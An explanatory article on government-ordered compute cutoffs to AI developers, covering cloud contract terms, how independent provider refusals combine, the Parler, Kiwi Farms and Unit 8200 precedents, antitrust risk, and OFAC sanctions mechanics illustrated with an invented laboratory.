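# Government-ordered compute cutoffs across every domestic cloud provider

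## What a compute cutoff is

A compute cutoff is the withdrawal of rented computing power from a customer. "Compute" here means the processing power that trains and runs AI models, which usually comes from specialised chips in data centres. Cloud providers are the firms that rent it out. A single provider can drop a customer for its own reasons. In an ordered cutoff, a government commands every provider under its jurisdiction to refuse a named customer or a whole class of customers.

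Large AI models need so much compute that few developers own enough. Egan and Heim (2023) argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that most developers rent compute because building and maintaining data centres is too expensive to be practical. A government that can stop the rental can therefore stop much of the work, whether it is worried about the model being trained or about a foreign military being behind the account. As of December 2026, no government is publicly known to have ordered all its cloud providers to drop an AI developer on safety grounds.

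### How a developer rents compute

For a small customer, renting a server is about as easy as opening an email account. The standard customer agreement for AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, was last updated in June 2026 and takes effect when the customer clicks to accept it. The customer needs a valid email address and a means of payment. It gets infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning servers, storage and networking on which it runs its own software. The provider keeps the machines working and normally does not look at the customer's code or data.

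Each of these machines is a node, a single computer that may hold several AI chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes two main ways to rent nodes: on demand, paying by the second or the hour, or by reservation for days or months. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network, called a cluster, and has to arrange for them long in advance.

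Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, is the best-documented example because it published a prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. It rents mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and between May and October 2026 it added deals with Elon Musk's SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) put its commitments for future cloud purchases at $475 billion or more, including deals with the smaller suppliers Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic must pay much of that sum whether or not it uses the capacity. The cloud firms own the data centres and the chips, so they can switch off the machines that even a customer of this size relies on.

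Anthropic spent years building software that spreads its work across different clouds and makes of chip, partly to depend less on any one supplier. If one provider dropped it, the others could in principle take over some of the load, but only if they had chips to spare, and the prospectus describes the market for compute as "intensely competitive".

Some customers rent from a reseller, a firm that buys cloud capacity and sells it on, instead of from the provider that owns the machines. The provider's contract is then with the reseller, and the provider may not know who the final user is. AWS's standard agreement forbids resale, so resellers need separate permission, but the ban does not help AWS recognise customers who ignore it.

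### What a suspended customer loses

Under the same agreement, AWS may suspend an account "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer poses a security risk, could expose AWS to liability, may be committing fraud, or has not paid. During the suspension, the customer loses the right to use some or all of the service but still owes any fees AWS bills for that period.

A compute cutoff first stops the jobs an AI developer is running, including training runs. Developers save copies of a half-trained model at intervals, so they lose at least the work done since the last copy. Those copies may be stored in the same cloud, along with the training data and the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. AWS makes customers responsible for their own backups. A developer that has its weights stored elsewhere loses time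 and computing capacity, but one without a second copy also loses access to the model for as long as the account stays closed.

The developer's users also lose service, because developers rent chips to run finished models as well as to train them. By Kahn's account, about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Cutting off such a developer would also interrupt work at many companies that had done nothing to prompt the order.

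Termination is harsher than suspension. AWS can end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, and the customer normally has another 30 days after that to retrieve its data. Neither period applies when AWS terminates "in order to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". *Common use of Return or Deletion of Customer Data Clause in Contracts*, from Law Insider's online collection of contract wording, includes a different AWS clause that allows 90 days for retrieval unless the law or a government order forbids it. Under either clause, a developer could lose its stored weights on the day of the order. Officials who draft a cutoff therefore have to decide whether to let the developer retrieve its files. They can allow it if they only want to halt further training, but will want to keep the weights out of reach if they fear the model itself.

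The largest customers negotiate their own terms. According to the investor site InterCapital, a SpaceX filing from May 2026 shows that either side can end SpaceX's compute contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. The notice period protects Anthropic if SpaceX decides to end the contract, but it would help little against a government order, because a provider cannot wait 90 days to cut off a customer it is legally forbidden to serve.

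### Chips, compute and finished models

A government can stop the rental of compute. It can also act earlier, by restricting the sale of chips, or later, by restricting access to a finished model. People often confuse these three measures.

A ban on chip sales can only stop chips that have not yet shipped. Egan and Heim point out that a government cannot recall an exported chip or control what its owner does with it, and that a buyer can combine small purchases into a large supply. A customer who rents compute never holds the chip, so the provider can see how much the customer uses and shut off access at any time. A sales ban also doesn't cover rental unless the law addresses it separately, and in 2023 Egan and Heim found no US restriction on using controlled chips through the cloud. US rules on AI chips have changed since then. Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close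 AI chip loophole* that the department released an interim final rule in November 2026 meant to close a loophole in them.

A compute cutoff does not require the developer's cooperation, whereas cutting off access to a finished model does. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). The government depended on Anthropic to carry this out, and the company responded by disabling the models for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The main attraction of a compute cutoff as a safety measure is that it would work on a developer that refused to stop or had lost control of its own system.

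A compute cutoff is crude. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that closing an account was highly feasible and already common practice, but that providers could not single out one model inside an account without seeing the customer's code or data. A provider that cannot tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one has to stop both. Short of closing the account, it can, for example, cut the number of chips or slow access during an investigation, but those steps also affect everything the customer runs.

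### Refusals and orders

A provider that drops a customer without legal compulsion is making a voluntary denial. Heim and colleagues similarly distinguish between a provider enforcing its own terms of service, to which it might add rules on AI safety, and a provider helping a regulator enforce a ruling. The two look alike to the customer on the day. But a voluntary denial binds only one firm, so the customer can switch to a competitor, while an order binds every provider in the jurisdiction, including those that would have accepted the customer.

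The line between a government-ordered cutoff and voluntary denial is less clear than the definitions suggest. AWS's termination clause covers government "requests" as well as law, so an official could get an account closed with a phone call, without court review. Such a closure still counts as voluntary denial, because AWS could have declined. Other providers would also be free to take the customer, unless officials had called them too.

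The US government's power to order a cutoff depends heavily on whether the customer is foreign. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the legal basis of most US sanctions, deals with threats from abroad, and export controls deal with transfers to foreign countries and foreign persons. Heim and colleagues examined the powers in a 2023 executive order on AI and in the cloud rule that the Commerce Department then proposed. The government could have made providers restrict an account or a whole foreign jurisdiction, but only in response to foreign customers with a demonstrated pattern of malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority to stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later, and none of these powers applied to risks from models developed in the US. A US developer is harder to cut off but not immune,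 as the Pentagon's directive against Anthropic showed.

### Who counts as a provider

An order to every cloud provider requires a list of providers, and three companies hold most of the world market for cloud infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle and China's Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX 3% and CoreWeave 2%. These shares measure business spending on all kinds of cloud infrastructure, so they are only a rough guide to who has AI chips.

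CoreWeave is one of the cloud providers specializing in AI chips that the industry calls neoclouds. Channel Dive also names Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda. They are much smaller than Amazon, but a cutoff has to include them because it fails if one willing supplier with a big enough cluster is left. Even 2% of a market worth $168 billion a quarter is more than $3 billion. An order that covered only the three largest firms would leave out 39% of the market.

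Resellers have to be on the list as well. Developers that supply their own compute are harder to place. Google, for example, builds AI models and runs them in its own data centres. Ordering Google to refuse itself as a customer would make little sense, so the government would have to command the company directly. Egan and Heim favour a wide definition of "compute provider" that could include this in-house capacity. Heim and colleagues adopt a wide definition so that an AI company cannot escape a rule by calling its usage internal.

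Anthropic is moving towards this borderline. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it has begun to commit to its own data centres. Partner firms will provide the buildings and power and run the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion, according to Forlini. Whether those partners count as cloud providers or something closer to landlords would depend on how an order defined "cloud provider". Synergy's ranking also lists Anthropic as a supplier, with 2% of the market, so one company can be both a possible target of an order and a firm that must obey it.

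### The steps, and the evidence for them

A government that wants to cut a customer off from all its providers has to work through roughly these steps:

1. Decide whether refusals by individual providers would be enough without an order.
2. Choose a legal power. For a foreign customer the US candidates are sanctions, the cloud rule that the Commerce Department has proposed, and export controls. A domestic customer calls for other law.
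3. Find the customer's accounts, including any in the name of a subsidiary or a reseller, and have the providers close them.
4. Extend the order to data centres abroad.
5. Deal with foreign providers, who may take the customer in, and with foreign governments, who may object.
6. Judge whether the customer really lost its compute or only changed supplier.

Since nobody has done all of this to an AI developer, the evidence comes mostly from financial sanctions, export controls on chips, and internet hosting companies that dropped a website. These cases are imperfect guides, and they don't all mislead in the same direction. The hosting cases probably make a cutoff look easier to escape than it would be for a frontier developer. A website is small and its owner can move it to another host quickly, while a developer in the middle of a training run needs tens of thousands of linked chips that few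 firms have free.

Sanctions could make a compute cutoff look either easier or harder than it would be. Banks have long had to verify who their customers are, but Egan and Heim found in 2023 that US cloud providers had no such duty before renting out advanced AI compute. A freeze that catches a firm's bank accounts might therefore miss some of its cloud accounts. However, Heim and colleagues note that far fewer firms can supply compute for frontier AI than can open a bank account, which should make the search shorter. Chip controls are a poor guide to how quickly a cutoff would take effect, because they restrict shipments rather than a service that is already running. Sanctions and export controls also fall almost entirely on foreigners, so they offer little help in predicting the legal and economic effects of cutting off a domestic developer whose models other businesses use every day.

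## Deciding whether voluntary refusal is enough

An official who wants to cut off a customer can start by asking cloud providers to do it voluntarily. AWS's standard contract already lets it drop a customer, and if other providers have similar terms, a request might be enough, without using a legal power that somebody then has to defend in court. Whether to compel providers instead depends mostly on the one least willing to cut the customer off, because the customer needs only one provider that will keep serving it.

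### The chance that somebody says yes

Suppose that n providers could serve the customer, and that each refuses with probability p regardless of what the others do. The chance that all of them refuse is p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. The customer finds a host in every other case, so its chance of finding one is:

1 − p^n

If ten providers are each 90% likely to refuse, the customer has a 65% chance of finding a host. If each is 99% likely to refuse, the chance is still about 10%. To get it below 5%, an official would have to make each of the ten about 99.5% likely to refuse.

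| Suitable providers | Chance of a host if each is 90% likely to refuse | If 95% likely | If 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% | 26% |

Voluntary refusal works only if every provider agrees to cut off service. If there are seven providers and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is about 48%.

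The formula is only a starting point, because real providers do not decide independently. They read the same news and notice when a competitor drops a customer. If all ten always made the same choice, they would in effect be one provider, and the customer's chance of finding a provider would fall from 65% to 10%. But a provider may also take a customer because its rivals have refused, since a customer with nowhere else to go will pay more.

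Providers also differ in capacity. A small developer that rents a few machines may have dozens of possible hosts, while a frontier developer may have three or four. Fewer providers therefore have to refuse the developers that worry governments most, but each provider is probably less likely to refuse them because their business is worth so much.

The average of p can also mislead. If nine providers are each 99% likely to refuse a customer and a tenth is 50% likely to, the average is about 94%, but the customer has a 54% chance of finding a host, nearly all of it from the tenth provider. An official with limited time should focus on the provider most likely to accept the customer.

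### How one refusal leads to others

Amazon's removal of the social network Parler in January 2021 suggests that hosts influence each other. Parler was popular with supporters of Donald Trump and reportedly had 15 million accounts, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*. Amazon had warned Parler several times about posts that broke AWS's rules, and stopped hosting it days after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January.

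Parler sued to get its hosting back. Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler* recounts its argument that Amazon's rejection had made it toxic to other hosting services. On 21 January a judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. By then Parler had only a bare-bones web presence, through a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). Parler had a reason to exaggerate the effect on other hosts because that effect was part of its lawsuit, and moving a site that large takes time anyway. Still, the refusals look more correlated than independent.

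The clearest example of refusals spreading is Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organised harassment campaigns. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) traces what happened after a Canadian activist targeted by the forum began a Twitter campaign on 22 August 2022 to get technology firms to drop it. The campaign was aimed mainly at Cloudflare, which protected the forum against attacks that flood a site with traffic. On 31 August Cloudflare defended its policy of protecting lawful sites whatever their content. Three days later it dropped the forum, citing an "unprecedented emergency and immediate threat to human life".

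DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor that was still protecting the forum, withdrew on 5 September. Another security service, hCaptcha, left on 6 September and a third protection firm, DiamWall, on 15 September. In October several of the internet's largest network operators, including Lumen and Zayo, blocked traffic to the site. These firms had different owners and were in different countries, and DDoS-Guard and DiamWall dropped the forum even though both said that policing content was not their job.

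The forum's earlier history fits the independent model better. Hundreds of server-rental companies banned it between 2014 and 2019, but other hosts remained willing to serve it, and Vu and colleagues found that the bans had no effect on its overall activity.

Refusing may also get harder for the last firms left. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek organisation that issues security certificates, announced that it would revoke the certificates for the forum's dark-web address. It postponed the decision a day later, after someone pointed out that only two authorities in the world issued such certificates. A careful company might hesitate more when it is one of the last two providers than when it is one of many, because its refusal may decide the outcome.

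### How much the refusals achieved

Vu and colleagues had been collecting the forum's public posts for years, so they could measure the effect without relying on press statements. They had 10.1 million posts by about 59,000 users going back to 2013, 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, and estimates of web traffic to the forum's six main addresses from July to December 2022.

The study compared the forum's activity before and after 3 September 2022, the day Cloudflare withdrew. The effect size for daily posts was −0.89, on a scale where −1 would mean that every day after the withdrawal had fewer posts than every day before it. The forum's main rival showed no significant change over the same months, so a general decline in such forums probably doesn't explain the drop.

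The forum went completely offline twice, from 19 to 26 September and from 23 to 29 October, and came back both times. By the end of 2022 its posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users had left, but about half of the core members, who had written most of the posts, stayed. About 1,500 newcomers joined. The forum regained its earlier level of activity at some point after the study period, though it later had trouble staying on the open web.

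One of the broadest joint efforts by infrastructure firms silenced the forum for about two weeks and temporarily halved its activity. Vu and colleagues consider that a success if the aim was to hurt the forum and a failure if the aim was to close it. An official dealing with an AI developer faces a similar question. Halving the developer's compute would slow its training, which may be enough if the government wants time to investigate. It would do little about a finished model that the government considers dangerous, because running a model takes far less compute than training it.

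Kiwi Farms recovered partly because its owner was technically competent and persistent, which would not be enough to get an AI developer new chips. But refusing the forum cost providers little. Most of the sites that Cloudflare protects pay it nothing, while a provider that drops a leading AI developer could lose billions of dollars.

Publicity would also have a different effect. Searches for Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold after Cloudflare's announcement, and its traffic briefly doubled as curious people visited. A public refusal would bring an AI developer few curious visitors, but every provider with spare chips would learn that a very large customer needed a new supplier.

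### The customer can see it coming

Microsoft's 2025 withdrawal of services from Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, shows how long a customer can keep its access before a provider voluntarily cuts it off. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on 15 August and hired an outside law firm to conduct it. On 25 September, fifty days after the first report, it disabled specific Israeli military subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

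The unit appears to have moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the article, according to the Guardian, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment, so the destination is unconfirmed. If the reporting is right, Microsoft's refusal came weeks after the unit had removed the data it most needed.

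The New Arab reported that Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from shifting the surveillance work elsewhere. Its president, Brad Smith, had told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that "Microsoft is not a government or a country". Microsoft probably could not have prevented such a move, because it can close its own accounts but has no control over accounts at Amazon.

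An AI developer with the same warning probably could not move a large training run in time, but it could copy its model weights. A public review would therefore be a poor choice for a government that wants to keep the weights out of reach.

### Why firms cannot simply agree to refuse

US antitrust law makes it risky for providers to solve these problems by agreeing to close all of a customer's accounts on the same date. A firm acting alone may generally choose its customers, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint refusal to deal with someone, which lawyers call a group boycott, can be such an agreement.

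A cloud provider that drops a customer on its own can fare well in court, as Amazon did against Parler. Parler claimed that Amazon had cut it off for political reasons and to favour Twitter. The judge called Parler's antitrust evidence "dwindlingly slight", according to SiliconANGLE's *Parler stays offline after judge blocks attempt to reinstate it on Amazon* (2021). The judge only refused to order immediate reinstatement, and Parler remained free to continue the case. But if cloud providers met and agreed to drop a developer, that developer would have much better evidence than Parler had.

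Even a little coordination can be enough to attract a lawsuit. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They say the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with the proposals. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

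These are allegations, and public agreement with an essay may fall well short of an unlawful deal. But the plaintiffs draw a distinction that matters here whether or not they win. They object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company that slows down on its own. By that distinction, a cloud provider that reviewed a customer and refused it alone would be safe, while ten providers that agreed on a conference call to refuse it would not. A developer that lost its compute would also have a far larger and more obvious injury than a subscriber whose chatbot improved too slowly.

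A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe work. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said the case arguably rules out weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

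The Chamber, a business lobby, asked its panel whether AI firms that agree to slow down for safety need special protection from antitrust law. Most panelists opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as letters stating in advance whether the Justice Department would challenge a firm's plan. Several thought existing law was already enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. Another respondent recalled a "long history" of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The panel was considering companies that slow their own releases. Shutting out another company looks harder to defend, so the optimists' answers may not apply to it.

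Legal uncertainty can also discourage the conversations needed before a joint refusal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs even from beneficial joint testing and information sharing. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that a joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 covered only publicly released models. Antitrust concerns may explain that limit, though the companies could have had other reasons to withhold unreleased models. Federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors date from 2000, and the agencies were revising them in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

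Congress could settle the question with an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow one for AI companies in the 2026 defence policy bill. But by Huamani's account, Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt the most powerful companies in history. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation, though he was giving a personal opinion. Given this opposition, an official should not plan on an exemption arriving in time.

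### How far an order removes the antitrust risk

A binding order removes most of the antitrust risk that arises when cloud providers all refuse service. Each provider then refuses because the law requires it, whatever its rivals do, and a plaintiff would struggle to explain why the firms needed a secret agreement to do so.

A request gives providers much weaker protection from antitrust liability than an order does. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that government employees' knowledge or tacit approval gave oil companies no immunity. If an official phones ten providers and asks each to drop a customer, their refusals are still voluntary. If the providers then call each other to check that everyone will go along, they create an antitrust risk that they would have avoided under an order.

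An order also protects only what it requires. If it names one developer and the providers agree among themselves to refuse the developer's business partners as well, the order does not protect that extra refusal. Nor would it protect them if they used meetings about the order to discuss prices or spare capacity, or if they jointly kept the customer out after the order had expired. A well-drafted order would therefore name the customer, set the time and leave the providers nothing to negotiate with each other. It could also route all communication through the government, so that no provider needs to ask a competitor what it is doing.

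Providers that want a customer cut off are safer openly lobbying the government for an order that binds them all. Even the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit accept that AI companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation.

### The case for leaving it to the firms

Speed is the best argument for voluntary denial. Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms 12 days after the campaign began. It had contacted police in several countries, but found the legal process too slow for the threat. Vu and colleagues imagine a British regulator attempting the same thing with court orders against one firm after another. They expect that each round of action, assessment and return to court would lengthen from hours to months. A single order to every provider at once would avoid most of those rounds, so their comparison counts less against that kind of cutoff. The government would still have to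 find a legal power and write the order first, whereas a provider can act under its contract the same day.

Voluntary denial also needs no statute. This matters most when the customer is a domestic developer, because the main US powers apply to foreign customers. A provider can refuse a US company over a danger that no legislator has yet considered, and it can tailor the refusal to the problem, as Microsoft did when it disabled some services and left others running.

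A government that can order every provider to drop a dangerous developer can also use that power against a political critic. Vu and colleagues raise this worry about British plans to let a politically appointed regulator seek orders against websites. Requests are harder to misuse because each firm can say no, and a single refusal can protect a critic just as it can defeat a well-meant request. If ten providers decide independently and each is 90% likely to give in to an improper request, the target still has a 65% chance of finding a host.

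That protection depends on the firms' independence. A provider that sells heavily to the government may find a request hard to decline, and the customer then has no order to challenge in court. Firms also have their own interests. Google rents compute to Anthropic and competes with it, so a refusal on safety grounds would invite the suspicion that Parler voiced about Amazon and Twitter. Cloudflare said that it would rather act on a court order than on popular opinion, but a few days later it acted without a court order.

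An official can start by asking providers to refuse a customer, then order them to if necessary. This makes sense when the customer is cooperative, when a short delay would do no harm, or when only two or three firms have enough chips and all of them already want to refuse. But every request gives the customer warning, and Unit 8200 reportedly needed only days to move its data. If the customer is likely to move elsewhere, the government should have the order drafted before it contacts the first provider.

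## Blocking a foreign customer through sanctions

The best-established kind of order for cutting off a foreign customer is a sanctions listing. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs US sanctions, puts the customer's name on a public list, and every US person must then stop dealing with that customer. OFAC does not have to write to each cloud provider or know which providers the customer uses.

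"US person" covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone inside the United States. This includes every American cloud provider, as well as the customer's American banks, staff and paying users.

### From emergency to listing

Most listings rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The President must first declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. According to the text in OFAC's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the threat must be "unusual and extraordinary" and come wholly or substantially from abroad. A new threat requires a new declaration, so a president could not use the emergency over Iran to cut off an AI laboratory that has nothing to do with Iran.

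The declaration is easy to make in practice. The President has to consult Congress "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately, but does not need its approval. An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and presidents usually do. They were still renewing a 2003 emergency over Zimbabwe in 2022, according to the notes in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which requires a veto-proof majority if the President objects, as Chief Justice Roberts noted in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

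The President then issues an executive order that sets criteria and lets the Treasury block anyone who meets them. Executive Order 13694 of April 2015, which OFAC lists among the authorities for its cyber sanctions, targets significant malicious cyber activity from abroad. A June 2025 amendment limited it to foreign persons. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* describes the January 2025 listing of a company with links to a Chinese hacking group.

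An AI laboratory that had broken into American networks might meet those criteria. One that was only training a dangerous model probably would not, so a cutoff on safety grounds would need a new order with new criteria. Officials would have to base them on facts they could support with evidence, such as the scale of a training run or a refusal to allow an inspection.

OFAC makes the designation itself. It assembles evidence, consults other departments and publishes the name, without holding a hearing or warning the target. IEEPA also lets the government block property "during the pendency of an investigation", so a freeze can come before the final finding. The target can sue or ask OFAC to remove it from the list. But judges usually defer to the government on national security, and the government may show a judge classified evidence that the target never sees.

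### What "any interest" covers

IEEPA covers any property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". OFAC's regulations define property to include contracts and services of every kind, and an interest can be direct or indirect. A cloud customer has an interest in its contract, its prepaid credit and its stored files. The provider owns the chips, but the customer has a contractual right to use them, which the provider is barred from honouring once the customer is a blocked person.

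Even a small interest held by a blocked party is enough to block a contract. If a blocked laboratory and a university hold a cloud contract jointly, the contract is blocked even if the university pays most of the bill. The wording also allows OFAC to reach some US organisations through their foreign connections.

OFAC has a separate rule for companies that a blocked person owns. Under guidance that it revised in 2014, a company is blocked automatically if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if its name is on no list. Suppose that OFAC blocks an invented foreign AI laboratory called Sablemere:

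| Ownership | Is the company blocked automatically? |
|---|---|
| Sablemere owns 60% of a subsidiary | Yes |
| That subsidiary owns 50% of a second company | Yes, although Sablemere's share of the second company works out at only 30% |
| Sablemere and another blocked person own 25% each | Yes, because OFAC adds their shares together |
| Sablemere owns 49% and appoints most of the board | No, because the rule counts ownership and not control, but OFAC can list the company by name |

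A provider that only checks its customers' names against OFAC's list will therefore miss some blocked customers. It also has to know who owns its customers.

### What each provider does on day one

Suppose Sablemere trains its next model on a cluster it rents directly from a large American cloud provider. It runs its public chatbot on a neocloud (a smaller provider that specializes in AI) through an American reseller. Its 60%-owned subsidiary keeps backups with a third provider, and Sablemere has just applied for an account with a fourth. When OFAC publishes the listing, each firm has to do something different.

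| Firm | Duty on day one |
|---|---|
| Large cloud provider | Stop the training run, close Sablemere's access, and hold its files and prepaid balance |
| Reseller | Stop the service, hold any prepayment, and tell the neocloud which machines Sablemere was using |
| Neocloud | Shut off those machines, although its contract is with the reseller |
| Backup provider | Freeze the subsidiary's account, although the subsidiary is not on the list |
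| Provider with the new application | Refuse it |

The reseller's message to the neocloud is mainly a practical necessity, because the neocloud may have no other way of recognising Sablemere. Without the message, the chatbot could keep running on American chips even if every firm that knew about Sablemere complied.

When AWS closes an account under its standard agreement, it normally gives the customer time to collect its data. A provider that holds blocked property cannot return it, and should not delete it either, unless OFAC grants a licence. Sablemere's half-trained model would stay on the provider's servers, where neither the laboratory nor a buyer could get it. The freeze would not affect copies that Sablemere keeps on its own machines in its home country.

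Blocked money goes into a separate interest-bearing account at an American bank. The provider must report frozen property to OFAC within ten business days and again every year. IEEPA allows the government to demand complete records of dealings in foreign property before or after a transaction. Officials could therefore ask large providers about Sablemere's accounts before listing it, though asking more firms raises the risk of a leak.

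Anyone who complies with sanctions in good faith is immune from liability for doing so. Sablemere therefore could not successfully sue the large provider for ignoring a 90-day notice clause. A provider that drops a customer only because an official requested it does not have this immunity.

### Penalties and licences

Civil liability under IEEPA is strict, so OFAC can penalise a provider that did not know it was serving a blocked person. Only criminal liability requires wilfulness, and it can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or $250,000, whichever is greater, and inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to $377,700 by 2025. A provider that sold Sablemere another $20 million of computing after the listing would risk a penalty of $40 million.

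OFAC rarely seeks the maximum penalty. In April 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC about $3 million for 1,339 apparent violations, mostly involving blocked Russian firms or people in Crimea. The maximum was about $405 million, but Microsoft had reported itself and OFAC did not consider the case egregious. Microsoft had made many of the sales through resellers and did not always know who the end customers were. Its screening also missed companies that were not on the sanctions list but were owned by blocked persons. Microsoft made these mistakes over seven years of software sales, so smaller cloud firms will probably make them on the first day of a cutoff.

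Strict liability also encourages providers to cut off too many customers. A provider that is unsure whether Sablemere owns 45% or 55% of a start-up will often refuse to serve it, because losing one account unnecessarily is better than risking a penalty.

OFAC can issue licences that allow dealings the sanctions would otherwise forbid. A specific licence covers one applicant, who might use it to return a hospital's files from a frozen account, and a general licence covers everyone. Many listings come with a general licence that gives the target's business partners a few weeks or months to wind down their dealings.

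OFAC used one in October 2026, in a case close to Sablemere's. The State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing the company's AI secrets. One was Ding's start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which promoted software for speeding up machine learning, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The others were MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, and three investment entities tied to it.

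The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which has its own criteria, so it needed no new executive order about AI. It had first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions have the same effect as an ordinary blocking order. The entries in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) block all of the entities' property and forbid every transaction with them except importing goods.

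OFAC put the five entities on its "Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List" rather than the better-known list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), so a cloud provider that screened only the SDN list would have missed them. OFAC also issued a general licence that permits certain wind-down transactions until 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). Three months is reasonable for investors who need to sell a stake, but it would be far too long if the licence let an AI laboratory collect its model weights. An order meant to contain a model would have to exclude cloud storage from any wind-down licence, or allow only the laboratory's own customers to retrieve their files.

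The grounds were theft rather than danger, and the targets were a start-up and its backers. The government has at least considered larger targets (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, July 2026).

### Banning a service to a whole country

OFAC can also ban a type of service to everyone in a country. An executive order of April 2022 lets the Treasury ban any category of services to people in Russia. In June 2024 OFAC used the order to ban IT consultancy and design services, as well as support and cloud-based services for enterprise management software and for design and manufacturing software. The ban, published in OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024), took effect three months later, on 12 September.

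The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Targeting Russia's IT Dependencies* (2024) lists some of OFAC's examples of prohibited services. An American company may not sell a Russian firm a subscription to cloud-based enterprise resource planning software, or send it a patch for computer-aided design software. The ban does not cover Russian entities that Americans own or control, services for foreign firms leaving Russia, or software the Commerce Department has authorised.

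OFAC aimed its ban on "cloud-based services" at the programs that Russian factories use to manage stock and design parts. Neither software category includes renting bare servers to train a language model. A Russian laboratory that was not itself blocked could therefore rent servers for that purpose without breaching this ban, though other controls might stop it.

| | Blocking one customer | Banning a service |
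|---|---|---|
| Who loses service | The named customer and companies it owns | Everyone in the country, apart from exceptions |
| What they lose | All dealings with US persons | Only the listed services |
| Stored files and prepaid money | Frozen | Not frozen |
| What the provider must find out | Name and ownership | Location and type of service |
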